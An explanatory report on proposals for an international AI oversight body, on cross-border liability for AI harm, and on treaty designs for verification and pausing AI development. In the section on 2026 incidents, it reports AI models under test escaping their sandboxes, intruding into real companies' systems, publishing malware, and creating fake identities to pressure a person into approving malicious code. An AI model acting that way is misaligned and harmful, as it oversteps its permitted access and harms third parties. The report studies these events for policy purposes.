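# Would an international oversight body for AI reduce liability uncertainty and safety risks?

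## What an international AI oversight body would be asked to do

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an institution that states create or recognize to set rules for AI, check whether those rules are followed, or both. It could be a treaty agency with inspectors in data centers or a small secretariat that writes testing standards for national regulators to adopt. Supporters commonly claim that such a body would reduce dangerous failures of AI systems and clarify the rules on who pays when an AI system from one country causes harm in another.

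The safety argument for an international body starts with how easily AI crosses borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that a country's own regulation may not protect it, because its residents can use foreign systems and can be harmed by accidents and misuse that begin abroad. The group, which included staff of the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also argued that a state expecting a large geopolitical gain from AI has a reason to regulate it too lightly.

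Countries are writing different AI rules, some voluntary and some binding. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that these differences leave governments and companies without shared rules on who is responsible when harm crosses a border. One example is cancer-detection software that was trained on data from patients in rich countries and misdiagnoses patients in poorer ones. Oweke thinks the United Nations (UN) could coordinate a remedy but leaves open whether it will.

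Whether an oversight body would reduce safety risks is a separate question from whether it would reduce liability uncertainty. Suppose an agency inspects every large AI company and serious failures fall by half. A clinic that suffers one of the remaining failures may still not know which company to sue, or in which country. Suppose instead that states set up a fund that pays every victim promptly. The number of failures may stay the same, or even grow if companies no longer pay for the harm they cause. The two questions are related because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, though the strength of that reason depends on the payment rule.

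### Basic terms

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Liability uncertainty means not knowing in advance who must pay, which test applies, which court will hear the case, and whether the defendant will be able to pay. Even a clear rule does little for a victim if the liable company has no assets or insurance. In AI cases, the first candidates for liability are usually the developer, which trains a model, and the deployer, which builds the model into a product or service and offers it to users. One company may be both.

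Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Because the category changes quickly, it is hard to specify in a treaty what a body should oversee. Some proposals set a threshold based on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model.

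International rules can be binding or voluntary. A treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, which means accepting its obligations after signing. Treaties usually reach companies indirectly, through the laws states pass to implement them. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Voluntary rules, or soft law, include declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of the field, notes that soft law is less precise and harder to enforce than binding law but can still carry force and win adoption.

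Governments pursued both voluntary and mandatory testing in 2026. By August the White House had just finalized a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Officials told developers that the planned testing would not cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing before release. A voluntary rule can improve safety if the few companies at the frontier follow it. It can do less to settle liability, because it may help a judge decide what counts as reasonable care but gives a victim no right to payment.

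### Kinds of risk, and the incidents of 2026

In an accident, a system fails in a way nobody intended, as the cancer software does. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Ho and colleagues had in mind people designing dangerous chemicals or software for attacking critical infrastructure. In a loss of human control, a system acts in ways its operators did not choose and cannot readily correct or stop.

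The kind of risk matters for liability as well as for prevention. When someone misuses an AI system, that person may be untraceable or unable to pay damages, so the victim seeks compensation from the developer. No person chooses the harmful act when humans lose control of a system, which makes it harder to determine whose carelessness, if anyone's, caused the harm.

Real cases do not always fit into one category, as several incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 showed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems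 of three organizations. In the tests, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had left a connection open. In one case, the models reached a database that held several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

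Meta followed in early August, saying that one of its models had reached the internet during testing by Irregular and exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The same report covered an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the national government bodies, generally called AI safety institutes, that test advanced models. Agents under test there had acted against real people and organizations, and one created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and the model stopped once it identified the companies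 as real.

Anthropic changed its view of whether its incidents were accidents or the beginnings of a loss of control. In July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means acting as a model's developers intend. On September 9, after further experiments, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise itself. This behavior falls well short of resisting operators, although the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and nobody stepped in to stop them.

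The episode gives limited support to the case for oversight. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the public learned of Google's incidents about seven weeks later, from a newspaper. A duty to report could have shortened that delay, but it would not have helped during the months when Anthropic itself did not know about the intrusions. The company's fourth incident dated from January and was discovered only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group that had agreed to investigate. The company's own first search had missed that incident, so its discovery during preparations for an outside investigation is a small point in favor of inspection.

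The same events also leave it unclear who is liable. A company that lost money through one of these intrusions could seek compensation from the developer whose model did the damage, or from the firm whose test environment was open to the internet. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that statement is about engineering practice and does not commit it to paying compensation.

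### Functions a body could have

Seven functions cover most of what an oversight body might do, alone or in combination.

- Assessing evidence: experts review research on AI's capabilities and risks and publish a common account of it. Ho and colleagues warned that they would have little to review. By comparison, 234 scientists wrote a recent global climate assessment, and they drew on 14,000 papers.
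- Setting standards: the body writes down what a careful developer, or a competent regulator, does. Negotiating international standards tends to be slow, and frontier AI changes fast.
- Testing models: the body's staff, or outside experts whom it approves, examine a model before release. They need deep access to the model, and the British incident is a reminder that testing can itself do harm.
- Collecting incident reports: companies or states report serious failures and near misses, so that others can fix the same weakness.
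- Inspecting: officials carry out verification, which means checking, by visits or technical means, that states or companies do what they agreed to do.
- Settling disputes: a panel or court decides whether someone broke a rule, or which country's courts should hear a claim.
- Compensating victims: a compensation fund, with money from industry or states, pays when the liable party's insurance does not.

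Inspection varies most in how intrusive it is. Ho and colleagues describe self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, as the least intrusive form. The international agencies for aviation and shipping go further and check whether countries adopt good regulations, and sometimes whether they enforce them. A similar approach for AI, called jurisdictional certification, would have an international body certify a country's AI regulation and leave that country to oversee individual companies. Inspecting large data centers would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues expected states to find it harder to agree as inspection became more intrusive.

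The same paper introduced a widely used scheme of four model institutions. It lists eight functions, from safety research to control of inputs such as compute, and groups them by which ones would work well together and have precedents.

| Model | Function | Existing precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
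| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency; Financial Action Task Force |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI or widen access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together for joint safety research | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER |

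Of these, the Governance Organization is the closest to an oversight body in the strict sense. Its strongest power would be monitoring, which the paper describing it rates as only a "maybe" for ensuring that companies develop and use AI safely, but a "yes" for managing rivalry between states.

Maas and Villalobos proposed a more detailed classification with seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy and regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilization and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. They counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions along these lines. They also described three alternatives to creating a new institution: states can rely on domestic rules with effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt an existing organization. They observed that recent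 trends in world politics often push states toward the last two.

Neither scheme has a category for settling disputes or compensating victims. Designers of AI institutions have focused mostly on risk and access, so the claim that an oversight body would reduce liability uncertainty depends on side effects, such as a safety standard that courts might use, or on adding new functions.

As of December 2026, no worldwide body can inspect an AI developer or compensate a victim. The UN has a forum for governments to discuss AI and a 40-member scientific panel, and China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. The September call for mandatory testing also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among its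 first signatories, but by November 20 its state backers had grown from 21 to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Three days later, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Executives whom President Donald Trump convened in September signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates,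 and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) had called for governments to agree on firm limits for AI by the end of 2026. In late November, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, was still urging states to begin talks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

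## Why liability for AI harm across borders is uncertain

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient to take two drugs that are dangerous together, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient lives in the same country as the chatbot company (the deployer), but the model's developer is in California. Whether the patient receives any money depends on which company is responsible, what the patient must prove, which court hears the case, which country's law applies, and whether the losing company can pay.

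### Who is responsible along the supply chain

Tran considers the deployer's liability relatively clear because the deployer chose to offer medical advice, deals directly with the patient and operates within reach of the local courts. The developer's liability is unsettled. The developer released a file that anyone could download, has no contract with the patient, may not know that the chatbot exists and cannot recall the copies that other companies hold. But a flaw in the original model can spread to every product built on it, and only the developer knows in full how it trained the model.

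Either company could have caused the dangerous advice, so each has a reason to blame the other. The original model may have learned something false about one of the drugs. The deployer may have introduced the error when it trained the model further on local medical texts, or written instructions that discouraged the chatbot from sending patients to a doctor.

The European Union (EU) has answered part of this question by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date set by a recent correction to the text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The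 Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A deployer that replaces the model inside an existing chatbot might therefore bring the chatbot under the new rules.

If the chatbot company also sold its product in Germany, an injured German patient could sue it as the manufacturer. The patient could also sue the maker of a defective component, which might be the original model, and each company would be liable for the full loss. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative in the EU can also be liable, so the patient may not need to sue a company outside the EU.

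The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts have not yet decided whether a large company's free release of a model qualifies, particularly when its license restricts how others may use the model. If it does, only the deployer is liable for a defect in the model. The Directive does not help the patient in Southeast Asia, because it covers only products on the EU market.

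The United States has no federal statute that settles who pays for harm from AI, so claims rest mainly on state law. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims only over defects in the chatbot app, not over the ideas it expressed. Wrong medical advice could count as either. The judge also let the family pursue Google as a component maker because they alleged that it took a substantial part in building its models into the app. A developer that only publishes a model for download is less involved than that. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

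State governments have also begun to sue. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot in 2026, against the same company, Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging negligence, deceptive practices and violations of product liability law, and seeking civil penalties and changes to the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

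On October 14 the attorneys general of Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, among other harms (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded that it already had protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies. These cases may clarify what American law requires of a chatbot company. But the states sue to protect their own residents, so a patient abroad could at most reuse their arguments and evidence.

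Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would shield developers from some claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their system, if they publish technical documentation. The shield would not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. The Trump administration wants federal legislation to replace state AI laws, but Oweke thinks it is unlikely to pass soon because Congress is deeply divided.

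Many other countries have no liability rules written for AI. Oweke describes how Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and rules for particular sectors, while India relies on non-binding guidelines that build on existing law. If the patient lived in Singapore, the claim would rest mainly on negligence and contract. A judge would have to decide how much care a model developer owes to strangers who use another company's product.

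### What the patient must prove

In a negligence case, the patient must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Doctors can testify that the two drugs damaged the kidneys, but the patient will find it harder to connect the advice to something a company did wrong. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a later test may not reproduce the advice, and the deployer may have since updated the chatbot. Even with full access to the model, an expert often cannot trace one sentence to a piece of training data or a design choice. Tran argues that this opacity, together with the number of companies involved, puts victims at a systematic disadvantage.

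Even under the EU Directive's strict liability, a claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The Directive eases that burden with access to evidence and with presumptions that the company can rebut, as HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains. They work as follows:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
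- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

These rules should help most when a company has informative records that it would rather not disclose. They help less when nobody knows why the model gave the advice, because a judge must then decide what is "likely" from the testimony of experts who cannot explain the model either.

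The presumptions apply only to product liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. If a European clinic carelessly relied on the chatbot, its patients would still depend on their own country's fault rules.

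Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm.

A victim needs records before any of these rules can help. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence, arguing that it should have warned the police. OpenAI refused to give the province the chat records, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

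OpenAI later asked the California court to keep the records sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their public release, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order made narrow exceptions, mainly for conversations about making weapons. She found that OpenAI's "vague reference" to Canadian privacy law did not justify secrecy, and that the company had not shown that a US law on electronic communications applied to ChatGPT.

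The patient in Southeast Asia would want the deployer's chat records and the developer's training and testing records. A local court can order the deployer to produce its files but has no direct power over a company in California. A US federal statute allows American courts to gather evidence for foreign lawsuits, but the judge can refuse, and the patient would have to pay for a second legal proceeding.

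### Which court decides, and whether its judgment counts abroad

In September, OpenAI asked a California court to dismiss dozens of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belong in Canada because they concern British Columbia's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. According to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued a California court could not compel much of the evidence about causation. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, defended the choice of California, saying that it is where OpenAI decided not to contact the police.

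OpenAI took the opposite position in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers had sued it for copyright infringement. The company argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on November 13, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Both positions can be reasonable, since copyright and negligence claims depend on different acts in different places. But the plaintiffs still spend time and money responding to them before any court has decided whether OpenAI did something wrong.

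The injured patient would face the same difficulty. Suing the deployer at home is simplest. The home court might also accept a claim against the developer because the injury happened there, but the developer can object that it never aimed its model at that country. If the patient sues in California, the developer can point out that the patient, the doctors and the deployer are all in Southeast Asia. American judges also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's.

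Once a court takes a case, it must still decide which law applies. One common rule, which Tran lists among the complications, applies the law of the place where the harm occurred. California judges compare the interests of the places involved and might choose either place's law. If the same flaw injured patients in 30 countries, courts could judge it under 30 laws, with different standards of care and amounts of compensation.

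Suppose the patient wins against the developer in the patient's home country. If the developer has no assets there, the patient must ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, whose members enforce many of each other's civil judgments, so state law governs enforcement. Most states enforce foreign money judgments, with exceptions that include unfair procedure and a lack of jurisdiction over the defendant. The developer could therefore argue again in California that the foreign court had no jurisdiction over it.

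Ratifying the Convention would be of limited help to this patient. Its specific ground for physical injuries applies only if the harmful act or omission took place in the country where the court sits. A developer that trained and released its model in California would argue that everything it did happened there.

Small claims may not be worth pursuing across borders. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The case would have raised questions of jurisdiction and applicable law, and he did not sue.

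### Whether anyone can pay

The chatbot company's liability is the clearest, but it may be the least able to pay. It could be a small firm that a single serious injury claim would bankrupt, while the developer may be very rich. Levy reported that Meta, which has released open-weight models of the kind in Tran's example, agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. The patient therefore has a financial reason to pursue the developer, even though the legal case against it is weaker.

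Insurance could fill the gap if it covered this kind of harm. Business policies traditionally did not mention AI, so companies could hope that a general policy would cover AI harm. Insurers are now adding explicit AI terms, which more often exclude cover than grant it, according to Fenwick, an American law firm. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

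The definition is broad, covering any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A medical chatbot clearly fits this definition. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Some insurers use broader "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if a claim involves the use or development of AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

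Cyber insurance or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers faulty software and services, can still apply to some AI losses, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). But these policies often exclude bodily injuries like the patient's. Insurers, including members of the Lloyd's market in London, have also begun to develop AI policies. The pilots that Tran describes cover financial losses from generative AI, especially from false statements by chatbots.

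The insurance a Southeast Asian company can buy depends on local insurers and the international firms that insure them, not directly on the American exclusions. Tran warns that many countries have weak insurance markets. The filings show that insurers in the world's largest insurance market want the option of not covering physical injuries from generative AI, just as the EU is making it easier to claim compensation for such injuries. The filings do not show how many policies now contain an exclusion.

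### What a single worldwide law would leave uncertain

If every country adopted the same liability law and enforced the others' judgments, some of the patient's problems would disappear because they arise from differences between countries, but others would remain.

| Question | Uncertainty from differences between countries | Uncertainty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Whether software is a product; whether the law exempts developers of free models | Which company introduced the error |
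| What must the patient prove? | Rights to evidence; presumptions of defect and cause | Why the model gave that advice |
| Which court and law? | Nearly all of it | Where to hold the trial when evidence is in two countries |
| Can anyone pay? | Insurance requirements; strength of local insurers | Whether insurers can price the risk; whether the deployer is solvent |

An international body could work on the middle column, and the EU is a favorable test of how far common rules can go. Its Directive forbids member states to keep or adopt rules that depart from it, apart from a few permitted options, and the 27 states share a court that interprets the text. Even so, many of them had made little progress toward passing national laws as the deadline approached, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Such delays affect victims because a directive binds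 private companies only through national law. A worldwide agreement would probably have weaker institutions and a more varied membership.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is about causation, not borders or opaque models. British Columbia claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Even if California and British Columbia had identical laws, the two sides would still disagree about what the police would have done with the warning.

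Better research might reduce uncertainty about how the model works, but a treaty cannot. A law can still decide who pays when the cause of an injury is unclear. If the deployer had to pay for every injury from its chatbot's advice, the patient would not need to explain how the model worked. The deployer would have to insure itself or recover the money from the developer, and the two companies could dispute the cause after the patient had been paid. States have already agreed by treaty to a rule of this kind for nuclear accidents.

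## A treaty agency with powers of inspection

Advocates of a binding AI agency also look to nuclear treaties, mostly those that limit weapons rather than those that compensate victims. They want states to accept legal limits on developing the most dangerous AI systems, and inspectors to check compliance.

### Why advocates want a binding agency

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction and that companies in several countries could build it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone,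 the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

A company that is cautious on its own also loses ground to its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said this year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. A treaty would let each side slow down on the condition that the others do too.

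That bargain fails if nobody can check compliance. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they doubt that voluntary registration would reassure either. The companies have a similar problem with one another. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts say the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

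The employees' statement supports the diagnosis more than MIRI's remedy. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." Coordination may also be easier than advocates fear. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that it is incredibly hard, noting that four of the people apparently caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. A deal among a few such people might come sooner than a treaty, but it would not bind newcomers.

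### Four designs

The advocates disagree about how much power an agency needs. The Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues described would at most monitor compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let development continue unless audits found an unacceptable risk. MIRI's draft would ban large training runs outright. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, in an essay by its chief executive and chief scientist, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

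| Design | What it covers | Who inspects | Who can stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization | Advanced systems that pose global risks | Left open | No international power to stop it |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a compute threshold, to be set later | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors; perhaps an international body | Institutes judge the risk; states enforce the pause |
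| MIRI draft | Training above fixed compute thresholds; large groups of chips; some research | US and Chinese inspectors; agency staff | The agency, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not specified | Not specified | Coordinated action through the organization; no voting rule |

### Which activities fall under the treaty

Most treaty proposals set their thresholds by the compute used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step on a chip. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so the lowest threshold would cover training runs 10,000 times smaller than the highest would. The EU's AI Act already applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

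Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Its advantage is that a regulator can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The conditional treaty would leave the number to AI safety institutes, which could revise it and add other measures. MIRI's draft has these fixed thresholds:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
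- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval, and the agency can monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training, although the agency can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

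Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. The draft therefore lets the agency lower the thresholds, and it also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." The restrictions would also be difficult to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of this research.

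A treaty could instead depend on what models can do. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI prefers compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Measured capabilities are more closely tied to danger than compute is, but the British AI safety institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

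Scholefield and colleagues contrast two answers to the harder question of who carries the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must, although they concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. Unclear evidence would stop development under Miotti and Wasil's approach but not under Righetti's.

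### What states declare and who inspects

MIRI's draft treaty requires states to declare any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find all such groups on its territory, move them into declared facilities and register their location, type and quantity. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

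The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed, so together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stayed just under the limit could carry out a small training run unnoticed, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

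A developer that wants to train a model between the two thresholds must first show the agency its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. If a state suspects a hidden site elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Once the agency's council calls for one, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

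The conditional treaty relies more on national bodies. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much compute each uses. AI safety institutes would test models during training, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and safety management. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might also carry out site inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. They note that an institute may be able to test in depth only models from its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa.

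Ho and colleagues leave the choice of inspectors open. They warn that states may fear losing secrets to a rival's inspectors, and suggest that automated monitoring could examine large training runs without exposing those secrets.

### Who decides that development must stop

Under MIRI's draft, which gives the most specific answer, the agency's technical staff can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior. An Executive Council oversees the staff and at first has only two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the staff's decisions. The agency's head can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

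These vetoes make it easy to block new training but hard to investigate a suspected violation. Either country can refuse to approve a monitored training run, but on the draft's wording, either could also cancel a pause order or block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the vetoes by giving the United States and China all the agency's information for their own investigations, and by allowing states to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

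Under the conditional treaty, if AI safety institutes decide that a model's risk is unacceptable, the states must make sure that its development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues give no voting rule for cases in which institutes disagree. The developer's home government carries out the pause, so it could delay if it wants the company to continue.

OpenAI has said what power it wants an international body to have, but not how the body would use it. In May, the company supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In the June essay, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote that one goal of an international organization should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed." In July, Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape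 its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also proposed a US-led forum to set standards that month.

Pachocki was more specific about enforcement in a September essay. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. At the UN Security Council, Altman then called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

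OpenAI and MIRI mean very different things by slowing down. The June essay also set out a plan for AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. MIRI's draft would restrict much of that research, and the halt might last for decades. OpenAI's proposal would require less of the companies, so they may accept it more easily, but states cannot know what they would be agreeing to until someone specifies who can trigger a slowdown.

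### A joint international laboratory

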